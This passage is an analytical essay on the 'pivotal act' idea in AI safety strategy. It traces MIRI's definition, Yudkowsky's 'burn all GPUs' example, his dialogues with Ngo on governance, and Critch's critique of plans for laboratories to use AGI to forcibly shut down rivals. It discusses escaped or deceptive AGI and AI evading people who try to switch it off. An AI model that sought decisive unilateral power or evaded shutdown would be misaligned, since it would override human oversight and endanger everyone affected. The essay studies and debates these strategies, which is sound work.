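Even so, the page warns that the researchers might fail to solve alignment. The act counts as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. The fifty are no longer in a race at the same speed as everybody else, and they have practically unlimited time to check their work. This partly answers Dai's objection that a small team could never find every hidden flaw in time, but fifty people may share a blind spot for 833 years, and no outsider could read their work as fast as they produced it.

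The example also shows that a pivotal act doesn't have to involve force. Uploading fifty willing researchers disables nobody's computers and leaves the rival laboratory free to continue. The political difficulty comes afterwards, when the researchers have an answer and somebody must decide whether to act on it. If a parliament debated their findings for one day, the researchers would experience 27 years. The page doesn't cover who would choose the researchers or whom they would answer to.

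In June 2022 the LessWrong writer Raemon complained in *Pivotal acts means something specific* that people were stretching the term in the way the page had tried to prevent. He had heard little of the term before 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI published a series of strategy conversations in 2021. He thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition, and were using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can be pivotal when somebody has a plan for using the extra time. A six-year delay is enough if a second project needs six years to make the world safe, but without such a project it only postpones the outcome.

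### What the definition leaves out

A definition this strict could rule out political approaches before anyone has examined them. Some of the page's examples suggest this. It rejects arguments that depend on "friendliness of nations toward each other", and it cites a paper on legal liability for factory accidents as an example of work that misses the point. Its list of potential pivotal acts contains only technologies, with no treaty or inspectorate: greatly enhanced human intelligence, and a task AGI that uploads people, prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, or develops nanotechnology that leads to one of the other items.

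Technical achievements can also fail the test. Curing cancer isn't pivotal, and neither is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The page also excludes an AI that only confirms whether chosen theorems have proofs, because nobody has found a way to save the world with it. Jessica Taylor recalls on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that she once suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars. Her colleagues at MIRI told her that an act had to be much bigger, and discussed ideas such as melting all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. In the same thread, Oliver Habryka counts an international ban on AI as a pivotal act. The definition allows this because it covers any act that changes the odds enough, whether a machine or a government performs it.

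The list of borderline cases is harder to defend. It includes a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. If this worked, it would prevent hostile superintelligences, which the page counts as pivotal when a task AGI does it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the page describes the AGI's act by its result and the government by its powers, and a government with those powers might still miss a secret project. But a task AGI might also fail, and the page assumes success only for the AGI.

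The page is also generous to human enhancement. People much cleverer than anyone alive today would make the world safe only if they chose to work on alignment and succeeded before others with the same gifts built AGI. A commenter on Dai's post raises this objection to his plan for producing more geniuses. Today's geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI, so a world with more of them would probably reach the same end faster. Yudkowsky could answer that minds of a wholly new kind would be a bigger change than a few more of today's geniuses. That may be so, but the benefit would still be indirect, much like the benefit of friendlier relations between countries, which the page does not count.

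The definition allows for governance, but its rule against small effects excludes governance measures more often than technologies. Political safety usually comes from many measures, such as licences, inspections, liability rules and export controls, none of which decides the outcome alone. Forty such measures that each added one percentage point would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 90 percent, but none of them would be pivotal.

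Commenters on Raemon's post argued over much the same point. One objected that complex systems mostly don't become safer through heroic changes. A defender of the concept replied that AGI is new, so the record of other complex systems is weak evidence about it, and that anyone who relies on a rule of thumb in the one case where it fails will die. The defender also complained that people prefer vague hopes because concrete plans force them to face unpleasant trade-offs. The first commenter answered that a SWAT team storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but that nuclear plants get most of their safety from many layers of protection that stop one failure from leading to the next. Raemon, who said he was generally confused about AI strategy, took a middle position. He thought that people who dislike the concept should stop using the word rather than water it down,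 but also that it had a real use, because many plans sound helpful without adding up to a way out of the danger. It is fair to ask anyone proposing forty regulations to show that together they provide one.

The definition also measures how much an act would help if it worked, but not how likely it is to work. An act that would raise the odds of survival from 10 to 90 percent is worth 80 percentage points. If the team has only a 1 percent chance of carrying it out, the attempt is worth 0.8 points on average, which is less than a certain gain of one point. Yudkowsky knew that such a calculation would be better than sorting acts into pivotal and not pivotal, and the page says the sorting would be unnecessary if anyone had solid numbers. Without those numbers, the rule favours acts with large effects over acts that are likely to succeed.

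### Eight steps backwards from a good future

At the end of 2017, the concept became part of a published strategy. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) started from the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely have brought it about, and repeated the question until it reached work that somebody could do now. Each step in the list depends on the one after it:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
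2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to acquire the knowledge and judgment for such a decision.
3. For the period to be stable, the acute risk period must already be over.
4. Somebody ends the acute risk period with a "risk-mitigating technology".
5. Task-directed AGI systems develop that technology.
6. Their developers build a minimal aligned AGI, which has only the capabilities the job requires.
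7. The developers are an "operationally adequate" project with a technological lead, and they understand in detail how their system works.
8. Leading researchers have steered the field early on towards kinds of AGI that are easier to understand and align.

The first two steps address one of the complaints against Friendly AI. MIRI now thought that anyone who rushed to settle on a vision of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes, so the long-term questions should wait until the emergency had passed. The pivotal act had to end the danger without deciding what came afterwards. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later defended this aim at length.

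Some readers of the sixth step misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as possible. Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He explained that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also leave out every capability they can, since each one is another thing to align and another way to fail. They shouldn't rely on the system being weak, because it might turn out much smarter than they intended. He thought a promising design would never search for dangerous solutions, rather than search for them and fail because it has too little hardware.

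The seventh step sets an equally high technical standard. Developers should be able to account for all the advanced thinking in their system, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen weakness. They should also make only changes that preserve this understanding. MIRI expected most kinds of AGI to fall short of this standard, and expected that nobody could align them afterwards without years of delay. Its own research was therefore on the eighth step. With a budget of about $1.9 million in 2017, it hoped to pass its results on to the groups likely to build AGI.

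The move from the third step to the fourth matters most for the charge of solutionism. The first three steps describe conditions that a government could share as goals. In the fourth, MIRI says it expects that ending the acute risk period will require a technology, and the remaining steps are about how to get one. MIRI says that several future technologies might serve and that AGI will probably arrive before any of the others. But it gives no reason why a treaty, or controls on computer hardware, couldn't end the period or at least prolong it safely. This argument is no better than the single sentence on treaties in the institute's 2010 paper.

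A footnote in the post says that other paths to a good outcome are less likely than MIRI's, but still likely enough for the global community to put some resources into them. The post doesn't name these paths, and a reader who asked Bensinger for examples got no answer in the thread.

Bensinger's other clarification explains how the footnote fits with the list. The eight steps were what MIRI's staff would be "least surprised" to see if the future turned out well, not the organization's own plan. Suppose that an AGI project has a 6 percent chance of saving the world and an international agreement has a separate 2 percent chance. If the world survives by one of these routes, the odds are three to one that the project did it, so the project is the "mainline" story. But both routes will probably fail, and an extra million dollars might still do more for the agreement if hardly anybody is working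 on it. MIRI's ranking was therefore compatible with serious work on governance. But the post gives no figures for either route, so nobody outside MIRI could check the ranking.

He also said that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI itself, a clear change from its early mission. In the discussion of Dai's post, Habryka recalls a later period of four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default, and he finds it plausible that its strategy moved closer to building its own aligned AI during that time. That research failed, which later helped push MIRI towards politics.

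### Who would be fit to run the project

MIRI left open what kind of institution would build the first AGI. It might be a small Silicon Valley startup or a large multinational collaboration, depending on how much money the work turned out to need. This is a broader view than Yudkowsky's in 2008, when he thought a local group was usually the most plausible actor. What mattered in 2017 was that the project be operationally adequate, and MIRI listed what this involves:

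- strong operational security, so that nobody steals the work
- research closure, the ability to keep dangerous results from spreading
- trustworthy command
- a commitment to the common good
- a security mindset, which treats a design as unsafe until there is a good account of why it is safe
- enough resources
- heavy priority for alignment work

The project also needs a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

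Two of the items are about the use of power, and Bensinger explained both when a reader asked. Trustworthy command means that everyone in the chain of command understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical leaders can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. A commitment to the common good covers the welfare of people alive today as well as humanity's long-term prospects. He added a requirement of moral humility, meaning not rushing to carry out every idea that sounds good.

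This is a theory of governance, but only for the inside of an organization. The rule about deleting code is good because it lets the people most likely to notice a problem stop the work, and protects them from an impatient chief executive. The commitment to the common good is weaker because, like Bostrom's principle of the same name, it has nobody to enforce it. Secrecy makes outside enforcement even harder, since a project that keeps its results from thieves and rivals can easily keep them from the public too. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain in a multinational collaboration, where several governments would expect to see the work.

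MIRI promised in 2017 to say more about these criteria. Yudkowsky had written a longer document on them that year, but the staff never produced a revision they were happy with. At Bensinger's suggestion, they released the original almost unedited in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Bensinger had earlier explained the delay by saying that some of MIRI's strategic thinking was sensitive and hard to word. For more than four years, outsiders had little information about what kind of organization MIRI would trust with a pivotal act beyond one sentence in a fundraising post and a reply to a comment.

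The published criteria allow political control. Under them, the engineers keep the power to stop the project, but nobody has a right to launch over a government's objection. A private laboratory whose directors answered to no government could meet all of the criteria, and so could an international laboratory whose member states had to vote before it acted.

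## "Burn all GPUs" and the argument that nothing milder would work, 2021 to 2022

The best-known example of a pivotal act comes from online conversations between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who said that coming up with governance plans was, in some sense, his full-time job. MIRI began publishing the conversations in November 2021. In them, Yudkowsky told Ngo that humanity would survive only if the first people to build AGI carried out a pivotal act, and gave the example of melting all GPUs. He used it again, as "burn all GPUs", in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long list of his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone.

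### What the example was for

Both times, Yudkowsky said that destroying the GPUs wasn't his actual plan. He thought it would be needlessly hard to align, because the AGI's machines would have to work safely all over a complicated world. He had an easier act in mind but didn't name it, since it too was outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without being dismissed as extreme. Destroying the GPUs was a stand-in that was about as powerful and about as shocking, and he could truthfully tell anyone who objected that he wasn't proposing it.

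He also used the example to test alignment research, asking how a proposal could help align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. In his view, many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because the system they describe either couldn't do anything so powerful or wouldn't be easy to align if it could.

Yudkowsky's denial covers only the particular act of burning all GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, and admits that otherwise it would be the right answer and he couldn't deny advocating it. So he did endorse acts of roughly this power. He didn't name the one he preferred, so nobody can judge its politics, which depend on the details. Readers can't tell whether it would destroy property in every country, as burning all GPUs would, or destroy none, like MIRI's earlier example of uploading fifty willing researchers.

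### Five premises

Yudkowsky never set out the argument for such an act in one place, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Several groups will become able to build AGI within a short time of each other. (Mostly technical)
2. One unsafe AGI is enough to kill everyone. (Technical)
3. Persuasion, regulation and treaties will not stop all of these groups in time. (Political)
4. Anything else that could stop them takes more power than people now have. (Technical, but it matters only if politics fails)
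5. No system with that much power is safe merely because it is weak. (Technical)

The conclusion is that somebody has to align a powerful system and use it for a forceful act.

Yudkowsky guessed in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading group gained the ability to destroy the world, five other groups would have it too. Weaker groups would follow as computing got cheaper and researchers published better algorithms. This is mostly a technical forecast, but it also assumes that nobody restricts the chips or the research. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, makes the same assumption when he summarizes the argument in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022). His first step is that people will very likely keep improving AI until they reach AGI, which is a prediction about governments and companies as much as about engineering.

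The premise about one unsafe system depends on there being no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a misaligned AGI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

Yudkowsky defended the premise about power by arguing that if stopping the other groups didn't take superhuman intelligence, people could do it now, and he knew of no way to do it. This argument works well against the hope that people have overlooked some trick, but less well against political action, because a government may refuse to do something this year and agree to it after a frightening accident.

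### Why a weak AI would not be enough

A weak pivotal act would need an AI too weak to be dangerous but still able to stop every other AGI project, and it would have to be something people can't already do without AI. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that no such act exists. He writes that having GPT-4 improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

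His reasoning is that rival developers are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If people can't stop them unaided, they need an AI that finds strategies they couldn't have found themselves, and such an AI is dangerous unless it is aligned. It would also be hard to train. An AI can get good at a game by failing millions of times, but it can't learn to destroy the world's GPUs that way. It would have to learn on safe, inexpensive tasks, and both its skill and its good behavior would have to carry over to a far larger task it had never tried.

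Ngo thought an AI might become far better than people at science without becoming dangerous in this way. Evolution shaped people to compete for power, while developers can train a network mainly to answer questions and understand data. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could do some reasoning tasks but became incoherent over longer stretches. In a later write-up of his views, Ngo began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges" while remaining very far from general. A more capable system of this kind might help solve the alignment problem before any AI tried to take over.

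Yudkowsky replied that abilities don't separate so neatly. A system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, and he expected the first AIs capable of world-changing engineering to be able to outwit people too, even if nobody wanted that. Nate Soares, who moderated, similarly argued that a plan that reliably changes the course of history has to include ways around whatever obstacles come up. People trying to switch the AI off are one such obstacle, so developers need a plan that gets around every obstacle except those people.

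Yudkowsky conceded that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, it might be possible to build a fairly shallow AI that could supply it, and that this would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. But he knew of no such theorem. Ngo suggested two political measures and faster alignment research, which Yudkowsky thought would need an even more dangerous AI than engineering would.

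People had looked for a weak pivotal act and hadn't found one. That is decent evidence that none is easy to find, but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that none exists. Even if no single weak act would be enough, many weak contributions together might be.

### Hotlines, mortgages and COVID-19

One of Ngo's political measures was to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky answered that countries in history books don't behave that way, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. Since the plan depended little on AI, he also asked why nobody was already doing it if it was possible. He begged people not to try, because he thought the attempt would backfire.

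The other measure was to give key decision-makers arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would scare them into holding back progress. Yudkowsky equated this with superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst ability to try to align. That objection applies to an AI that talks a president into signing a treaty, but not to a laboratory that shows inspectors its own AI trying to escape, since the laboratory is only presenting evidence. Yudkowsky could reply that he had been giving people arguments for twenty years and governments hadn't acted. Still, a demonstration with an existing machine is harder to ignore than an argument about a future one.

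In his next exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that he knew in any detail how governments would react. He said he could offer only weak defaults, which he drew from a few precedents.

The most hopeful precedent Yudkowsky considered was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both worked to avoid a nuclear exchange and even installed a direct line between their leaders. He took this as the upper limit of cooperation and doubted that today's governments could reach it. He expected something more like the mortgage crisis of 2007, for which governments made no preparations before people started to default. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that any particular government, such as the American or British one, would prepare for AGI no better than this.

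His third precedent was COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration stopped hospitals from using tests they had developed. The official tests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were giving bad results, and the shortage of testing was about to do much greater harm. He concluded that a government will do exactly the wrong thing, in some specific way that nobody can predict.

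Ngo pointed out that one could draw a different lesson from the same events. Governments had been very willing to restrict new technology over a small risk of large harm, even at huge expense, and many had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky called this reading absurdly optimistic. If it were right, he said, governments would also have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and they hadn't. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's view "cherrypicks pessimistic interpretations", though he said he wasn't predicting that governments would do well.

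Ngo was right about this. The reply about gain-of-function research is good because it shows that governments often restrict the wrong things. But an AI halt mainly requires governments to forbid something valuable and accept the loss, and during the pandemic they did that on a scale few people had imagined. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen the lockdowns or even realized they were an option. His rule of thumb had failed to predict one of the largest government interventions in living memory, so it was a poor basis for ruling out another. The hotline is also weaker evidence for his view than he thought. The two superpowers agreed to install it in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so a near-disaster had made governments more cooperative.

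### Uranium and computer chips

In a dialogue that MIRI published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether countries could control AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that thirty years after the first bomb, anybody could build one in their back yard, and that governments were too incompetent to prevent it. Ngo admitted that he would have had no good answer then. People could work out effective controls only once they knew how bombs were made, including how to enrich uranium. He thought AI would offer similar openings for control, and that limits on computing power already looked like one.

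Yudkowsky cited the biological weapons treaties as a failure and named Carl Shulman as his source. Shulman, who was following the conversation, said that the major powers hadn't cared much about biological weapons and had signed an agreement with no means of verification. For nuclear and chemical weapons, they did agree to verification, and it worked. He thought the AI equivalent of the biological treaty would be an unenforced statement of safety principles that everyone signed while building AGI anyway. Yudkowsky called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". But Shulman's account undermines general pessimism about treaties, since it ties their success to whether governments care and can check on each other.

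Yudkowsky agreed that the world had handled nuclear weapons surprisingly well, but thought AGI would be much harder to control. Not every country can mine uranium, and nobody gains from starting a nuclear war. An AGI would be more like a machine that produces more gold as its owner turns up a dial, but destroys the world if the dial passes some unmarked point. Every owner would be tempted to turn it a little further. AGI software would also keep improving, so building an AGI would take less and less hardware.

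Yudkowsky did accept that controlling the chips could buy time. He granted that if governments held all the chips used to train neural networks and allowed no more public GPU farms, the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for seven years, provided that turning up its power was no more tempting than setting off a bomb and everybody knew where the danger began. The seven years came from an OpenAI estimate, cited by Ngo, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result 44-fold over that time. At this rate, a system that needs 44,000 chips today would need 1,000 in seven years and about 23 in fourteen. Those 23 chips would fit in a closet, where inspectors would have a much harder time finding them than a building with 44,000. Yudkowsky also worried that an entirely new method could bring the number down much faster, and that governments would then have to control individual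 GPUs.

This is the best argument in the dialogues against relying on regulation. *AGI Ruin* concludes that even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

But destroying all the GPUs would also only delay dangerous AGI. Factories could make new ones, and researchers could keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. To prevent this permanently, the team's AGI would have to police chip production indefinitely, which would amount to governing an industry. Otherwise, the team would have to use the delay to do something else, such as solve alignment properly. A treaty could provide time for the same purpose, so Yudkowsky can't dismiss it just because it would only cause a delay.

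### Christiano's many smaller contributions

Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* the same month in "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI might well disempower humanity irreversibly, but thought the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways without any one of them being decisive, such as by speeding up alignment research and producing convincing evidence that unaligned AI is dangerous.

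They could also use up what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a rogue AI released today might find millions of badly protected computers to run on and many easy ways to make money. If aligned systems had already secured the computers and taken the profitable work, the rogue AI would have much less to grow on.

Yudkowsky had already answered parts of this in the dialogues. An AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering. His reply about manipulation also applies to some kinds of evidence. He would presumably say that better defenses don't stop the next laboratory, as he said of GPT-4 on Twitter. Soares answered that systems built from huge numbers of shallow patterns, like those of 2021, could neither destroy nor save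 the world. He expected a sudden change when AI began to make deep, coherent plans, and thought the real problems would start then.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. If AI goes from helpful to overwhelming in a few weeks, there is no time for many small contributions to add up, but over ten years there might be. The same MIRI series includes a long debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky about this. Yudkowsky mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody scaled it up. He also told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so he was wrong about the order. That doesn't show that the last stage will be slow, but governments and researchers have already had more time with capable AI than he expected.

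Christiano also objected that a laboratory able to take away the world's powerful computers could dictate a new political order, and that existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. He argued that preferring this route to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about the details of policy, and that Yudkowsky didn't seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence. Christiano agreed that a sufficient change in policy would be unusual by historical standards, but he considered it much more likely than Yudkowsky considered human survival.

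### How much depends on the forecast

Yudkowsky considered governance through monitoring, persuasion, treaties and control of chips, and gave a reason for rejecting each. A reader's *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* describes his choice: preventing further AGIs might "require high levels of coordination", but an AGI could probably do it. Because he saw the political alternative, this isn't the solutionism trap as Selbst and colleagues define it. His argument depends on a forecast that governments will fail, and on that failure being more certain than the failure of his own plan.

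A rough calculation shows how confident the forecast must be to rule out politics. Suppose Washington and Beijing each have a 70 percent chance of making no useful preparation for AGI, which fits Yudkowsky's "over 50%". Both prepare in 9 percent of cases if they decide independently, and in 30 percent if each always does what the other does. If a third of such joint efforts succeed, politics has a 3 to 10 percent chance of saving the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the chance of being saved by a "miracle", meaning a favorable surprise that his model didn't predict, was less than 10 percent. The 70 percent and the one third are invented, and a pessimist could choose worse numbers. But because Yudkowsky gives his own side such poor odds, he can't dismiss politics merely by showing that it will probably fail.

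He also said little about who should decide. To show how low he set the bar for alignment, he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Many people might accept that too if the alternative were the near-certain death of everyone. But a government that was less sure everyone would otherwise die would have good reason to refuse, and his argument includes no way for it to do so.

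The dialogues left the political premise largely unexamined. Ngo twice turned the early conversations back to how AI systems think, partly because he felt less expert on geopolitics and found it more sensitive to discuss in public. After the exchange on nuclear weapons, Soares said they disagreed mainly about whether AI would quickly become dangerous as it became more general, and about how easily politics or unthreatening AI could end the acute risk period. He suspected they could not make progress on the political disagreement until Ngo had thought about governance strategies, and Ngo expected to need a long time to find concrete plans he was excited about.

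Ngo had complained early on that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". The framing assumes that the world ends unless somebody can name the plan that saves it, so a critic who thinks governments might react in some useful but unforeseeable way has no plan to offer. Yudkowsky didn't disclose the act he preferred, so he never had to defend a specific plan.

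## Andrew Critch's case against pivotal act intentions, April 2022

Andrew Critch criticized the intention to carry out a pivotal act, so he did not need to know which act Yudkowsky preferred. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), posted on 19 April, less than two months before *AGI Ruin*, he described what happens to an organization and its neighbors while the organization plans to shut everybody else down.

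Critch is a mathematician who was a research fellow at MIRI in the mid-2010s and co-wrote one of its best-known technical papers, on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He later joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He took the danger from AI as seriously as his former colleagues did, and in 2020 he and David Krueger published a long research agenda on preventing AI from causing human extinction.

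Critch criticized plans to build or support an institution that would use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He defined force as violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. For example, a team might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their hardware. It might have its AI generate mass media campaigns until the law closed the other companies, or display a frightening weapon and tell them to stop "or else". His criticism therefore covers "burn all GPUs", but not peaceful acts such as uploading fifty willing researchers.

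### How many people held the view

Critch had heard the argument for such a plan from dozens of people in and around effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements that supplied much of the early interest in AI risk. Some, joking or half joking, said that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but told him when pressed that they didn't mean it. At least a dozen others were serious, and told him that laboratories should stop other laboratories by force "because otherwise it won't get done". He didn't think that most people in these communities agreed, and he said that leading laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to either.

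Critch's account is one person's memory of private conversations, and he doesn't name anyone or say how many people he had talked to in all. As a former MIRI researcher living in Berkeley, he would also have heard the argument more often than most. A dozen sincere believers would be a noticeable share of the few hundred people then working full-time on AI safety, but a tiny share of everyone who went to the same events. His testimony is therefore good evidence that the idea had spread beyond MIRI's writings, but not of how common it was. His remark about the laboratories is weaker evidence, because a company that planned to disable its rivals would have good reason to hide it.

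### What the intention does to a team

Critch argued that the damage begins with hiring, because the project needs people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will distrust neighboring institutions, which will then become less willing to work with them. As the team grows, its members will know each other less well, and some will leave for other employers. A new colleague who questions the plan will start to look like a potential traitor. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch thought this would make it hard to stop them from doing something rash that raised the risk of extinction.

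Critch presents all this as prediction and offers no historical cases. The Manhattan Project is mixed evidence for his view. Thousands of people worked on it in secret without the team falling apart, which counts against his prediction about internal trust, though a private AGI team would lack the army and the declared war that held the project together. But many of the scientists had joined out of fear of a German atomic bomb, and when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't have one, Joseph Rotblat was, as far as historians know, the only one to leave for that reason, which fits Critch's prediction about restraint.

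MIRI's 2017 rule that technical leaders must be free to abandon the project might reduce the rashness Critch feared. But it does not improve relations with outsiders, and MIRI's secrecy requirement would probably worsen them.

A commenter on the post agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but argued that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should use it. On this view, good teams would not need to race each other, since each would be equally happy for another to win. The commenter acknowledged that a team might act without being sure its AI was aligned, but thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could handle that risk, and asked whether teams had any reason to be systematically biased.

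Critch had already described one source of bias, the wish to finally make a difference. But even unbiased teams can make mistakes. Suppose five teams each have an unsafe AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one team goes ahead. The proposed norm also requires teams to agree on who is good, and rivals seldom do.

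### The missing premise

In the second part of his post, Critch set out the argument he kept hearing:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its developers don't align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware.

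Critch accepted the first two statements, except that he wanted the second to say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". Most of his objection is in this change, because even if the world has to stop the other projects, it doesn't follow that the laboratory must do it. A laboratory with AGI doesn't have to use it directly against anybody. Even before it has AGI, it will probably develop abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who can then help to regulate the technology.

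One reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Critch had conceded too much. The reader argued that a safe AGI might protect people from an unsafe one by developing vaccines against its viruses, threatening to shut it down if it attacked, or helping rival groups reach agreements. The first project might also grow faster than the others because of its head start. The reader later noticed that this argument had a gap, since a careful project may lose its head start because care takes time.

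Adam Scherlis, another commenter on that forum, denied that anyone was committing a fallacy. He said people who favor pivotal acts are "much more pessimistic" than Critch about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act. Their argument relies on the premise that nobody else will do the job, and once that premise is stated, the argument no longer has the gap Critch pointed to. Yudkowsky had stated the premise and defended it at length in his dialogues with Ngo, and the people Critch quotes had stated it in the words "otherwise it won't get done". The charge of fallacy therefore fails against them, though Critch could still object that a few words do little to justify using force against every other laboratory.

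John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked how a demonstration was supposed to lead governments to stop dangerous AI when they hadn't banned gain-of-function research on viruses, the example Yudkowsky had used against Ngo. Wentworth added that the virus case should be much easier, because people know what a plague looks like, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and because gain-of-function research has no huge industry behind it. Another commenter expected impressive demonstrations to make things worse by showing investors how much money there was to make.

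Alyssa Vance gave a better account of how a demonstration might work. She wrote that a shock can change politicians' priorities, though it doesn't make them any cleverer, and that this rewards people who have prepared. Someone who had met everyone at the US Food and Drug Administration, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before COVID-19 arrived would have won approval much faster. On this account, a laboratory would need a draft law, a method of inspection and some trusted officials ready beforehand, besides the demonstration itself. Critch's post has none of this detail. He wrote that there were "many viable options" for regulating AI, and a commenter who asked to hear three got no answer in the thread.

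Demonstrations also need time to persuade governments. One commenter imagined a team with an aligned AGI that can do almost anything, and a rival whose misaligned AGI is a day behind. If the team blew up Mars to prove that AI needs regulating, the commenter argued, governments would spend the remaining hours panicking. The commenter preferred that the AGI quietly disable the rival's system. Critch's alternative depends on a gap of months or years between the first frightening AI abilities and the first AGI able to kill everyone, but Yudkowsky expected that gap to be short.

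In the same thread, Wentworth also accepted that planning a unilateral pivotal act would cause trouble, but argued that the important question was whether it would reduce the chance of extinction more than working for joint action would. He said Critch had listed the drawbacks of one route without comparing it with the other. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years of fear and panic that must come before it. Wentworth said he had included those years, and that acting alone was still more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude".

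Wentworth was right that the post has no comparison, but his own is hard to believe. Multiple orders of magnitude means a factor of at least 100. If a careful team has a 5 percent chance of building an aligned AGI in time and using it well, governments acting together would need to have at most a one in 2,000 chance of succeeding. He didn't offer nearly enough evidence for odds that low. A year later, he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his gain-of-function comment because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI. He still didn't expect a ban.

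### Idea A and Idea B

In the third part of the post, Critch separates an idea he accepts about destroying computer hardware from one he rejects. Idea A, for "Alright", is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation building one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that burns out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which would be much better than bombing a data center. Idea B, for "Bad", is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such weapons.

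He gave three reasons against Idea B. First, using an AGI to invade other people's property is frightening in itself, and more so because the AGI might be deceiving its operators. Second, a laboratory that has this plan gives its rivals more reason to race, since the winner will take everything, including the right to decide how AI safety should work. Third, employees change jobs and talk, so rivals will learn about the plan and fear for their physical safety, because a raid on their hardware could easily go wrong and hurt someone.

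People make the same division elsewhere. They accept that a city has armed police, but they would be alarmed if its largest company trained a private force to close down competitors it considered dangerous, even if some of them really were. The police answer to a court and a budget committee. A company that judges its own rivals also has a financial interest in finding them dangerous, even if its directors are sincere.

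But Critch left out most of what makes police acceptable. "Humanity" has no army and no procedure for ordering a strike. If the irresponsible nation in his example has nuclear weapons, destroying its data centers might start a war, and somebody would have to decide whether the risk was worth it. Idea A takes that decision away from the laboratories, but Critch doesn't say whether it should go to the UN Security Council, where such a nation might have a veto, or to an alliance of willing states.

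Scherlis argued that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. If someone worries about extinction in a world where most organizations don't, telling them that the job belongs to the UN doesn't help unless they can persuade the UN to care. Still, he agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by a single laboratory is harmful. He thought that urging it on laboratories one has little influence over might be the worst of both worlds, because the talk itself does harm and is unlikely to achieve anything.

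In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky called Idea A obviously impossible in real life and "a fairytale about what you wouldn't need to do in a brighter world". He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be vastly simpler. Critch replied that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were judging from outside the universe, but that he didn't think giving up on cooperation with mainstream institutions was productive.

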